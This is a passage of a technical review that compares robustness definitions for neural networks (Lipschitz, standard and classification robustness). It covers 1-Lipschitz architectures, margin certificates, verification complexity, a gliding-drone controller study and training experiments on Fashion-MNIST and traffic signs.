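Casadio and colleagues also mention weight projection, a method by Gouk and co-authors. After a training step, it shrinks any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a set limit. If a layer's weight matrix has a norm of 1.5 and the limit is 1, dividing the weights by 1.5 brings the norm down to 1.

### Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

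If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, their product is at most 1 however many layers there are. This is the most common design Brau and colleagues found. To get a bound of L instead, an engineer can multiply the final scores by L. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the signal doesn't fade as it passes through the layers.

One way to get such matrices is to add a penalty to the classification loss, as Parseval networks do with (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. This penalty is zero only when the matrix W is orthogonal, but it competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and the constant isn't guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, Lassance and colleagues report a test error of 10.2% for a Parseval network, 11.9% for an ordinary one and 20.9% for a network with the constraint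 built in. The comparison is rough because the architectures differed, but it fits their observation that the Parseval network didn't strictly enforce its limit.

Parameterisation gives an exact guarantee. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and the network converts it into an allowed weight matrix, for example with W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has the form

[0, a; −a, 0],

and its matrix exponential is a rotation by the angle a. A rotation preserves lengths, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz whatever values the optimiser gives θ. The conversion makes each training step slower, but for many designs the program can store W once training is over.

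The optimiser can also update the orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would turn a rotation matrix into one that also stretches or shrinks, so the optimiser keeps the part of the step that changes the angle and moves to another rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this method. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for the weights of ordinary convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, so *LipNeXt* replaces these convolutions with shifts of the image.

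Limiting the weights isn't enough if the activation function wastes part of the allowance. The function |x| has a constant of 1, but a plain ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2. GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of values, avoids this:

1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), with a constant of 1.
2. GroupSort puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
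3. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|, again with a constant of 1.

ReLU can do the same if the layer also passes its input through unchanged, since x + 2 · ReLU(−x) = |x|. Such a layer is 1-Lipschitz, although multiplying the constants of its parts wouldn't show it. Brau and colleagues report a proof that these residual networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They know of no general proof for several outputs, which classifiers usually have.

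Standard attention layers, which transformers use to relate the parts of their input, have no global Lipschitz constant. They multiply representations of the input together, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input gets larger. They can still satisfy LR in a bounded ball. Brau and colleagues describe several Lipschitz replacements for these layers, but know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

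### The state of these methods in 2026

Ordinary training can produce networks whose output changes very steeply with the input. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which the top score of an ordinary ResNet-56 leads by 10.2, but a Euclidean change of about 0.07 to the image removes that lead. Closing a gap of 10.2 between two scores requires moving the output by at least 10.2/√2, or about 7.2, so LR at this image needs an L of at least about 100 for any ε of 0.07 or more.

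Lipschitz networks have become much larger. Hu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. At ε = 1, they report up to 8% higher certified robust accuracy (which Leino and colleagues call verified-robust accuracy) than earlier Lipschitz models.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy from adding computer-generated images. They also cite a CIFAR-10 result in which doubling the training set added about 5%, so each further gain of that size needs twice as much data as the last. The best CIFAR-10 network they cite reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, but it has no proof of robustness.

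The guarantees also depend on the software that calculates them. Many programs estimate a spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose and measures how much it stretches. No vector stretches by more than the norm, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the calculated safe radius is 11% too large. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error.

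Brau and colleagues describe a check of the software for Leino and colleagues' abstaining classifier. The check revealed flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, yet a larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

### Is L hard to interpret?

Casadio and colleagues call LR the most desirable of the four definitions but also the least interpretable. L relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs, and they argue that in most domains the two distances have no meaningful relationship. For MNIST, for example, they ask what it would mean for the output distribution to move by at most twice the distance between two images.

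With softmax scores and the ℓ∞ norm, L = 2 means that changing every pixel by up to one of MNIST's 256 brightness levels changes each digit's score by at most about 0.8 percentage points. If the pixels change by up to ten levels, each score changes by at most about 8 points. An engineer may not know whether L = 2 is strict enough, but the same is true of δ = 0.05 in SR.

The objection is stronger in other settings. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the same network's L 255 times smaller. Under ℓ2, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8 for an MNIST image and 4.8 for a 48 × 48 image, so L is hard to compare across image sizes. If the outputs are raw scores, L depends on their scale, as δ does, so the L = 10 that Casadio and colleagues used means little on its own.

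In control and regression problems, L can be easier to interpret than δ because it is a sensitivity with units. For the perfect braking-distance network from the previous section, an error of 0.5 m/s at 20 m/s changes the predicted distance by at most 1.27 m, so LR holds with L = 2.53 metres per m/s. If the engineer fits a sensor with half the error, the same L halves the limit on the braking-distance error, whereas SR with δ = 2 m doesn't give a smaller limit.

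The example also shows why a single global L can be a poor fit. At 40 m/s, the correct braking distance changes by about 5 metres per m/s. A limit of 2.53 would make the correct answers impossible at high speed, while a limit of 5 would let the network be twice as sensitive as necessary at 20 m/s. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* makes the general point that no single constant is best for every region of the input space.

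L is also harder to interpret when the inputs have different units. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) treats the constant as a limit on how sensitive a robot's actions are to its observations. According to the paper, earlier work on humanoids typically used the same limit in every direction. If the observations include both angles and speeds, the same number then limits the change in action per radian and per metre per second. Engineers can instead set a separate limit for each input.

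The choice of norm matters less for a guarantee against sensor noise. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) shows that limiting the Lipschitz constant L under ℓ∞ is enough. Noise of at most ε under ℓ1 or ℓ2 is also at most ε under ℓ∞, so the action still changes by at most εL.

### A controller for a gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* applies LR training to a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, and the aim is to descend along a straight line. Its network takes six numbers describing the drone's velocity, rotation, pitch and position, and returns the position of the centre of mass. The network has three hidden layers with 6, 4 and 1 ReLU neurons, and it learned to imitate a conventional controller from nine simulated flights.

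To train for LR, the program used PGD to find a damaging input near each training point. It then added the highest ratio of output change to input change to the ordinary error. This loss has no target L, so a flatter controller always lowers the added term, and only the ordinary error keeps the output from becoming constant.

The engineers scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1 so that one ε could apply to all of them. In the model, horizontal position ranges from 0.48 to 41.7 and pitch from −0.93 to −0.07, so a scaled change of 0.01 is about 0.41 in position but 0.0086 in pitch. The engineers would have to convert L back for each input to read it as a physical sensitivity.

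They didn't verify LR itself, which Marabou had failed to prove for any image in the original four-way comparison. They report that they couldn't include the distance between the two inputs in the formula, so they checked a fixed limit on the output change, which is a form of SR. Linear arithmetic can express LR under ℓ∞, because LR is violated when the output changes by more than L times the change in each of the six inputs. But a solver limited to non-strict inequalities would return x̂ as a false counterexample, since both sides are zero there.

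The paper and its code also use a surprising fixed limit, L/ε. The largest input distance in the ball is ε, so replacing the distance with its maximum gives a limit of L · ε. At ε = 0.01, L/ε is 10,000 times looser. The printed code checks only whether the output falls too far, not whether it rises too far.

These are the percentages of training points that passed. At all the other settings tested, both networks passed at every point.

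| ε | L | Ordinary training | LR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | timed out | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | timed out | 13.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 92.5 |

LR training helped slightly wherever both networks have a result. The exact percentages are harder to trust, because the ordinary network's first and third rows have the same limit, L/ε = 0.1, but the pass rate is higher for the larger ball. That is impossible if both rates cover the same points and the program checked the printed formula.

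The engineers also tested whether the controller would always pitch the drone down when it was far enough above the target line. LR training reduced the distance at which Marabou could prove this from 46 to 30. For the matching property below the line, the distance stayed at 42. The engineers consider these distances too large to be useful.

The clearest improvement appeared in tests with CORA, a tool that calculates every state the drone could reach. The engineers varied the starting height from 1.43 to 4.29 and fixed the other five starting values. Using CORA, they proved that the LR-trained controller would bring the drone within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but they couldn't prove this for the ordinary controller. They caution that the LR-trained network may have learned the steering task better, since they didn't match the two networks for accuracy.

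## When one definition implies another

Casadio and colleagues sort the four definitions into two pairs. LR and SR limit how far the output moves, and LR is stronger. ACR and CR constrain the class, and ACR is stronger if the scores come from softmax and η is above 0.5. They find no implication between the pairs in either direction, and the 2022 version calls them incomparable. That is correct for CR and SR in general, but under simple conditions on the output at x̂, a definition in one pair can imply a definition in the other.

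### From Lipschitz to standard robustness

Suppose a network satisfies LR(ε, L) at x̂. For every x in the ε-ball,

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂| ≤ L · ε.

The first inequality is LR, and the second holds because x is at most ε from x̂. The network therefore satisfies SR(ε, εL). Casadio and colleagues trained for LR with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, which implies SR with δ = 1. Their SR training used δ = 10, a limit ten times looser.

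LR also limits how far the output can move at every distance below ε. It is equivalent to requiring SR(r, rL) for every radius r up to ε, because an input at distance r from x̂ satisfies the LR inequality exactly when its output moves by at most rL.

The 2021 formulas compare the output with the label instead of with f(x̂), and the same two steps work for them. But no softmax classifier can satisfy the label form of LR, so the 2021 implication is only vacuously true for softmax classifiers.

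### Why SR does not give a usable L

A ReLU network with one input shows why the converse fails. Let x̂ = 0 and

f(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 0.05), with k > 0.

SR with δ = 0.05 does not imply LR(ε, L) for any fixed L. A counterexample is a network whose output is 0 up to x = 0, then rises with slope k to 0.05 and stays there. This network satisfies SR for every ε, however large k is. But its output at a small positive x is kx, so LR requires L to be at least k. If k is greater than L, the network satisfies SR and violates LR(ε, L).

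Each of these networks still satisfies LR with its own L, namely k. The 2022 version of the comparison makes the stronger claim that some SR networks are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This reverses the order of the quantifiers, and it is false for finite ReLU networks. Such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, each of which stretches distances by at most some finite factor. Along a straight line from x̂ to x, the output changes by at most the largest of these factors times the distance, so that factor can serve as L. Brau and colleagues note that all feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. To violate LR for every L, a function needs a jump or an infinitely steep slope at x̂, as √|x| has at 0.

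The stronger claim would have been correct for the 2021 formulas. The argument in that version is that, for any fixed L, one can make |x − x̂| small enough to violate the inequality. This works for the label form because an imperfect network already violates the inequality at x̂. It doesn't work when the formula uses f(x̂), because the output change can shrink as well.

SR gives a usable L in two special cases. In the first, f is linear plus a constant throughout the ball. Halving a perturbation then halves the change in output, so SR(ε, δ) implies LR(ε, δ/ε). In the second, the system only receives images stored with 256 brightness levels. Any two different images are then at least 1/255 apart under ℓ∞, so a change in output of at most δ is at most 255δ times the distance between them. For example, SR with δ = 0.05 implies LR with L = 12.75 on stored images, but not on the real-valued inputs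 between them.

### Four changes to a 7

To compare SR with CR, Casadio and colleagues imagine two images of a 7. The network gives one an 85% probability of being a 7 and the other 51%, and a small perturbation changes these scores. They don't choose a δ, so the table uses 0.05 with the max norm (ℓ∞). It also assumes that the digit 9 gets the rest of the probability and that no other input in the ball does worse than the perturbed images.

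| Score for 7 at x̂ | Score for 7 at x | Change | SR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 0.02 | Holds | Holds |
| 85% | 45% | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |
| 51% | 91% | 0.40 | Fails | Holds |
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | Holds | Fails |

For any δ from 0.02 to just under 0.40, SR and CR agree on the image classified with high confidence and disagree on the one classified with low confidence. At δ = 0.40, SR holds in all four cases, including the drop from 85% to 45%, so the two definitions no longer agree on the high-confidence image.

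Casadio and colleagues say a similar analysis holds when LR replaces SR or ACR replaces CR, but each replacement complicates it. With η = 0.52, ACR already fails at the uncertain x̂, so ACR and SR both fail when the score rises from 51% to 91%. Whether LR holds depends on how far the input moved. With L = 0.5, a score change of 0.02 satisfies LR only if the input moved by at least 0.04.

The example also doesn't fit the SR formula in the 2021 preprint where it appears, because that formula compares the output with the label. A rise from 51% to 91% reduces the distance to the label from 0.49 to 0.09, while a drop to 49% increases it to 0.51. No δ can make the formula fail for the rise and hold for the drop. With δ = 0.5, the formula gives the same result as CR in all four cases.

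### Is CR wrong about the uncertain image?

Casadio and colleagues argue that CR gives false positives and false negatives on uncertain images. In their view, it allows an unjustified jump in confidence to 91% but counts a harmless drop to 49% as a violation.

Calling these results errors requires an independent standard of failure, which depends on how a system uses the scores. Suppose a machine sorts letters by the most likely digit. A rise from 51% to 91% leaves the letter in the same bin, but a drop to 49% sends it to the wrong one. Only the drop matters here, and it violates CR but not SR.

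Now suppose the machine sends a person every letter whose top score is below 90%. The drop to 49% does no harm, because the person reads the letter either way. The rise to 91% removes the human check, so SR identifies the change that matters.

The case against CR is strongest when people use the scores as probabilities. Casadio and colleagues stipulate that the network is right to be unsure about the original image. If the altered image is equally ambiguous, a score of 91% is unjustified. But the score rises for the correct label, which reduces the cross-entropy from 0.67 to 0.09, so adversarial training, which they pair with SR, would not penalise the change. The examples therefore show that users can need different properties, not that CR is mistaken.

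### How a margin connects SR to CR

Under the max norm, SR(ε, δ) implies predicted-class CR(ε) if δ < M/2, where M is the margin at x̂, the top score minus the second-highest. SR means that each score changes by at most δ within the ball. In the worst case, the top score falls by δ and the second-highest rises by δ, which shrinks the margin by 2δ. Since 2δ < M, the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the ball. If the prediction at x̂ is correct, true-label CR(ε) follows as well.

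For the 85% image, M is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so any δ below 0.35 guarantees that the class stays the same. For the 51% image, M is 0.02, so δ has to be below 0.01 to guarantee this.

Under ℓ2, the two scores can't both move by the full δ. If they change by a and b, then a² + b² ≤ δ², so |a| + |b| is at most √2 · δ, which it reaches when the two changes are equal in size. The condition is therefore δ < M/√2.

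LR connects to CR in the same way. At distance r from x̂, the output can move by at most Lr. Under the max norm, the class is safe as long as Lr < M/2, which means

r < M/(2L).

LR constrains only inputs inside the ε-ball, so r also can't exceed ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and L = 2. For the 85% image, M/(2L) is 0.175, so every input in the ball keeps the same class. For the 51% image it is 0.005, only slightly more than one brightness level.

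Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the ℓ2 version, which gives a safe radius of M/(√2 · L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.34, the radius is 0.24. Brau and colleagues report this radius for a 1-Lipschitz network on the CIFAR-10 image from the previous section. On the same image, an ordinary ResNet-56 lost a lead of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07. The Lipschitz network's lead is thirty times smaller, but its prediction holds under a change more than three times as large. A margin therefore measures robustness only if the Lipschitz constant is known.

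For the max norm, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives the condition as M > Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant, but the derivation above requires M > 2Kε. The printed condition fails for the scores x and −x, which have Lipschitz constant 1 and a margin of 0.2 at x̂ = 0.1. It would certify every radius below 0.4, but the scores tie at x = 0, which is 0.1 away.

### Why a certificate can be too small

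The margin conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the two scores are 1 + 10x and 9x, with x̂ = 0. The margin M is 1 and the Lipschitz constant L is 10 under the max norm, so M/(2L) gives a safe radius of 0.05. But the first score leads by 1 + x, which falls to zero only at x = −1. The true radius is therefore 1, twenty times larger, because the two scores rise and fall together.

A program can avoid this loss by bounding the difference between two scores instead of each score. Tsuzuku and colleagues do so using the weights of the last layer. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko bound how fast the differences can change near x̂. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes. A global constant must be large enough for those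 sharp changes, even when x̂ is far from them. LR at a single centre avoids this problem and is enough for the margin argument, which only compares f(x) with f(x̂).

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how large the loss can be. For an ordinarily trained small network, the median certified radius was 0.012 under ℓ2, while the median change their attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimate that the loose upper bound on the global constant accounts for a factor of about 40.

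Their training method enlarges the certificates directly. For a target safe radius of c, it adds √2 · c · L to every raw score except that of the true class before computing the loss. The true class then ranks first only if its original lead was large enough to guarantee that radius. With c = 0.1 and L = 2, the lead must be more than about 0.28. If c is too large, the network with the lowest loss is one that gives every input the same scores.

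This training raised the median certified radius of the small network to 1.02, and the attack's perturbations were then only about 1.7 times as large as the certified radii. On SVHN, a larger network trained this way classified 96.38% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.31% for one trained with ordinary weight decay. Under an attack of Euclidean size 0.5, the first network's accuracy was 55.11% and the second's was 20.98%.

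If all 784 pixels can change, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees safety under ℓ∞ only for changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that Kolter and Wong's earlier, much slower method could defend the same network against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 on more than 94% of examples.

### What "incomparable" still means

Neither SR nor CR specifies the margin of the output at x̂, so the drop from 51% to 49% can satisfy SR but not CR, and the rise from 51% to 91% can satisfy CR but not SR. As Casadio and colleagues say, neither definition implies the other for all networks and images.

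An engineer can find the margin by running the network once on x̂. If SR holds with δ = 0.05 and the margin is more than 0.10, predicted-class CR needs no separate proof. How often this helps depends on how many images the network classifies confidently.

SR also implies ACR when the true class scores at least η + δ at x̂, because SR lets that score fall by at most δ within the ball, which leaves it at η or higher. For the 85% image, SR with δ = 0.05 guarantees a score of at least 0.80 throughout the ball, above the 0.52 threshold.

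In the other direction, ACR implies SR without any extra condition on x̂. As with the cross-entropy bound in the section on standard robustness, if the softmax score for the true class stays at or above η, no score can vary by more than 1 − η. ACR(ε, η) therefore implies SR(ε, 1 − η) under the max norm. Casadio and colleagues overlook this when they rule out any relationship between the pairs. But at their threshold of 0.52, the implied δ is 0.48, which is too loose to be of much use.

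### How hard the properties are to check

Wurm states in his 2024 paper that checking CR, SR or LR is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the max norm. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, such as the record of linear pieces in the first section. Such a problem is co-NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP, and nobody has found a fast method for any co-NP-complete problem.

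Deciding whether a logical formula is impossible to satisfy is co-NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns this problem into a question about the outputs of a ReLU network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and a satisfying assignment makes every clause true. Each network input represents one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds up the satisfied clauses, subtracts one less than the total number of clauses and applies ReLU. Its output, g, is 1 at any satisfying assignment and 0 everywhere if none exists. When every input is ½, g is 0 whether or not the formula can be satisfied.

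Wurm uses this network to study other properties, but the network also gives a short proof that robustness is hard to check. Let x̂ be the point where every input is ½, and let ε = ½, so the ball contains every assignment.

- For CR, give class 1 a constant score of ½ and class 2 the score g. Class 1 wins throughout the ball unless a satisfying assignment gives class 2 a score of 1.
- For SR, use g as the only output and set δ = ½. A satisfying assignment moves the output by 1, which is too far.
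- For LR, use g as the only output and set L = 1. At a satisfying assignment, the input has moved by ½ and the output by 1.

Each property therefore holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

This construction also fills a gap in the 2024 proof for LR. That proof uses the number of satisfied clauses as the output and assumes that it grows linearly from the centre to each assignment, with L = 2m − 1 for m clauses. But the contribution of a clause with several true parts grows faster. One counterexample uses the eight clauses that contain a, b and c, each either plain or negated. No assignment satisfies all eight, so the proof requires LR to hold with L = 15. If all three inputs move from 0.5 to 0.6, however, the output rises from 0 to 2.4, which exceeds the limit of 15 × 0.1 = 1.5.

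The 2024 paper shows that checking LR under ℓ1 is in co-NP but leaves open whether it is co-NP-complete. The network that computes g can also be used to prove that it is. With n variables, every assignment is at ℓ1 distance n/2 from the centre. If ε = n/2 and L = 1/n, the output may change by at most ½ at an assignment, so LR again fails exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.

According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), deciding whether every allowed input gives an acceptable output is co-NP-complete even for ReLU networks of width 4. But Wurm shows that if every neuron is linear, checking CR, SR and LR under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ takes polynomial time.

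### Equal difficulty is not equal meaning

Wurm's 2024 paper also shows how to turn a question about SR into one about CR. Take a digit classifier f with ten outputs. The new network runs f on both x and x̂ and returns 21 numbers:

- the ten differences f(x)ᵢ − f(x̂)ᵢ,
- the same ten differences with the opposite sign,
- the constant δ.

If δ is the largest of the 21 numbers throughout the ball, allowing ties, then no score changes by more than δ. The original network therefore satisfies SR exactly when the new one satisfies CR with the constant as its required class.

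The new network's classes describe changes in the original's scores, not digits. One class, for instance, means that the score for 7 has risen by more than any other score has changed. With δ = 0.05, a drop from 51% to 49% violates CR in the original network, but the differences are only 0.02, so the constant is the largest output and the new network satisfies CR. A rise from 51% to 91% produces a difference of 0.40, so the new network violates CR even though the original satisfies it. In his 2026 paper, Wurm describes similar translations between other properties as statements "about cost and not about meaning".

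Properties in the same complexity class can still differ in how hard they are to check in practice. The class describes how the time needed grows in the worst case, not the differences that matter for a particular verifier. Marabou has proved CR for some images but failed to prove LR for any in the original four-way comparison.

### What changes under ℓ2

Checking CR or SR is at least as hard under ℓ2 as under ℓ1. Wurm adds layers that map every input in the Euclidean ball to a point in the smaller ℓ1 ball inside it. A program that could quickly check the new network under ℓ2 could therefore quickly check the original one under ℓ1.

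His proof that the problems are in co-NP doesn't carry over (see the first section). He suggests that complexity may increase sharply, but this seems too pessimistic for CR. Once the certificate fixes each neuron's linear piece and the rival class, the remaining task is to find the violating input nearest to x̂, a convex quadratic problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The same method doesn't work for SR if the output distance is also Euclidean, because finding the largest output change isn't a convex problem. The 2026 paper shows that a privacy property called inversion resistance is co-NP-complete for every ℓp norm in which p is a fixed positive integer, so a non-linear norm doesn't always take a problem out of co-NP.

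Casadio and colleagues note that engineers who choose ℓ2 generally have to use incomplete verifiers. Lipschitz certificates are a practical alternative, because a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run to produce a safe radius.

### Implications and their conditions

The table uses the max norm for inputs and outputs unless it gives another norm. M is the margin at x̂ and m is the number of classes. If predicted-class CR holds and the prediction at x̂ is correct, true-label CR also holds.

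| Property that holds | Property that follows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | SR(ε, εL) | None |
| SR(ε, δ) | LR(ε, L) | No L works for all networks; L = δ/ε works if f is linear, apart from a constant, in the ball |
| ACR(ε, η) | True-label CR(ε) | Softmax and η > 0.5 |
| True-label CR(ε) | ACR(ε, η) | Softmax and η ≤ 1/m |
| SR(ε, δ) | Predicted-class CR(ε) | M > 2δ; under ℓ2, M > √2 · δ |
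| LR(ε, L) | Predicted-class CR(r) | r ≤ ε and r < M/(2L); under ℓ2, r < M/(√2 · L) |
| SR(ε, δ) | ACR(ε, η) | The true class scores at least η + δ at x̂ |
| LR(ε, L) | ACR(r, η) | r ≤ ε and the true class scores at least η + Lr at x̂ |
| ACR(ε, η) | SR(ε, 1 − η) | Softmax |
| True-label CR(ε) | SR(ε, δ) | Softmax and δ ≥ 1 − 1/m, which is 0.9 for ten classes |
| CR or ACR | LR(ε, L) | No L works for all networks |

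## What happened when networks trained for one definition were tested on the others

The implications in the previous section apply to networks that satisfy a definition at x̂, which training rarely achieves for every image. To see how much of the benefit still carries over, Casadio and colleagues trained networks for one property and tested them on others. They first needed a way to score a network that satisfies a property around some images but not others.

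### Three measures of compliance

Let X be a set of images, |X| the number of images in it, B(x̂, ε) the ball around x̂, and P the condition on the output. The term 1[...] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Each outer sum runs over the images in X.

- Constraint satisfaction: (1/|X|) · Σ 1[P(x) for all x in B(x̂, ε)]. This is the share of images for which the property holds.
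- Constraint security: (1/|X|) · Σ 1[P(A(x̂))], where A(x̂) is the input that an attack finds near x̂. This is the share for which the attack finds no violation.
- Constraint accuracy: (1/|X|) · Σ (1/n) · Σ 1[P(x)], where the inner sum runs over n random samples from the ball. This is the average share of samples that comply.

Suppose X has four images. P holds throughout the ball around the first image. It fails in 1% of the second ball, where the attack finds a violation, and in 0.1% of the third, where the attack misses it. It fails everywhere in the fourth. Satisfaction is then 25%, security is 50%, and accuracy is about 75%.

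Satisfaction can never exceed security or accuracy, because no attack or random test can find a violation in a ball that has none. Either security or accuracy can be the higher of the two, because an attack that follows a poor gradient can miss a violation that random sampling would find.

Constraint security therefore depends on the attack as well as the network. For the CR attack scores on MNIST in the section on approximate classification robustness, each network was attacked using the same logic it was trained with. In their 2026 study, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also used a QLL loss to attack all the networks. This lowered the score of the Gödel networks from 94.7% to 0.3%, that of the STL networks from 68.5% to 8.2%, and that of the DL2 networks from 70.4% to 23.1%. The QLL networks stayed at about 68%. The scores under the QLL attack are much closer to the shares that Marabou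 could prove.

Verifiers can leave some balls undecided, so the share they prove is a lower bound on constraint satisfaction. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used a 30-second time limit. In one of their experiments, Marabou proved the property for 15.2% of the images and left 17.8% undecided, so the true figure is between 15.2% and 33.0%.

Fischer and colleagues also used a different name, "constraint accuracy", for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security. Some older scores don't involve a ball. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) quotes a result from the original DL2 experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in which training raised compliance with a Lipschitz constraint from 5.62% to 99.78%. That constraint compared images in the dataset with each other, so a network can meet it for nearly all such pairs and still violate LR close to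 every image.

### Why random samples nearly always complied

The near-perfect scores on random samples from the section on classification robustness (100% for SR and more than 98% for ACR) measure constraint accuracy. But when Casadio and colleagues later used Marabou on an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network, they proved SR for only 0.5% of the images.

The linear model from that section shows how both results can be right. For a 28 × 28 image, the worst perturbation changes a score by 48 times the standard deviation of the changes from random perturbations. For a 48 × 48 image, the factor is 83.

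If δ = 10 and the standard deviation is 1, an attacker can move the score of the smaller image by 48, but fewer than one in 10²² random samples violates SR. Taking more samples would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The networks that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained without any constraint show the same gap for CR. On MNIST with ε = 0.2, 94.0% of random samples kept the correct class, but none of the images kept it under attack.

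### The attack experiments of 2021

The 2021 preprint used two image datasets, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. The second dataset, a reduced version of the German traffic sign collection GTSRB, has 12,660 training and 4,170 test images, each 48 × 48 pixels.

The networks were small even for the time. Each had a hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons and an output layer that limited every score to between −100 and 100. Training lasted 100 passes through the data. Casadio and colleagues kept this design fixed and changed only the training method, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10, η = 0.52 and the ℓ∞ norm. These were the accuracies on unaltered test images, in per cent:

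| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Augmentation, random copies | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation, FGSM copies | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Cross-entropy as the constraint loss | 87.6 | 92.4 |
| SR constraint loss | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| ACR constraint loss | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| LR constraint loss | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy the most. The preprint reports a drop of 11 percentage points, which matches the gap between adversarial training and FGSM augmentation on traffic signs. Compared with ordinary training, the drop is 8.9 points on traffic signs and 3.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

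The fifth row suggests that this drop comes from how the loss is weighted. Adversarial training used only the loss at the perturbed image. The method in the fifth row used the same PGD search and cross-entropy loss, but it kept the ordinary loss at full weight and added the loss at the perturbed image with a weight of 0.2. Their accuracy on traffic signs differs by 8.9 points, so the weighting alone can change accuracy more than the choice between SR, ACR and LR did.

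Casadio and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD over a range of attack sizes, using each property in turn to decide what counted as a violation. The LR-trained networks did better than the SR-trained ones against both SR and LR attacks, and the preprint reports 100% standard robustness for LR training. Both kinds of network did worst against LR attacks. Training for ACR didn't help against SR attacks, and the preprint describes a similar failure for SR training against ACR attacks.

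The appendix of the 2022 version gives a milder account of that second failure. It reports that SR training, LR training and adversarial training gave considerable protection against ACR attacks, though less than against SR attacks. Adversarial training gave the best defence against both, followed by LR training. Only the LR-trained Fashion-MNIST network had any real resistance to LR attacks.

Data augmentation did worse than ordinary training against SR attacks, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. Larger raw scores may be the reason. Adding two copies of each image triples the number of weight updates in 100 passes, and training with cross-entropy keeps widening the gaps between scores after the network classifies an image correctly. Larger scores tend to change more when the input changes, so the change in output may exceed δ = 10 more easily even if the predicted class is no more likely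 to change. Setting δ relative to the size of the scores could test this explanation.

### What Marabou could prove in 2022

The preprint left constraint satisfaction for future work. For the 2022 version, Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou on 200 test images, using networks with only 30 hidden neurons. The accuracies in the table above belong to the larger networks, so they can't be combined exactly with the proofs. For Fashion-MNIST, Marabou proved each property for the following percentages of images:

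| Property | Ordinary training | SR training | LR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 0.5 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| CR | 1.5 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| LR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 65.8% figure can't be a share of exactly 200 images, because 65.8% of 200 is 131.6. One image may be missing from that count, since 131 out of 199 rounds to 65.8%.

Training for standard robustness (SR) improved SR but barely changed classification robustness (CR), which rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, a difference of one image. This is the clearest evidence in the experiments that training for one definition can leave another almost unchanged. Training for Lipschitz robustness (LR) raised both SR and CR, but Marabou couldn't prove LR for any image on any network. The proofs don't cover approximate classification robustness (ACR), so the evidence on ACR comes only from attacks and random samples.

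### Did the stronger property help?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property protects better against violations of a weaker one, because LR implies SR. The table's SR row appears to confirm this, with 100% for LR training and 65.8% for SR training.

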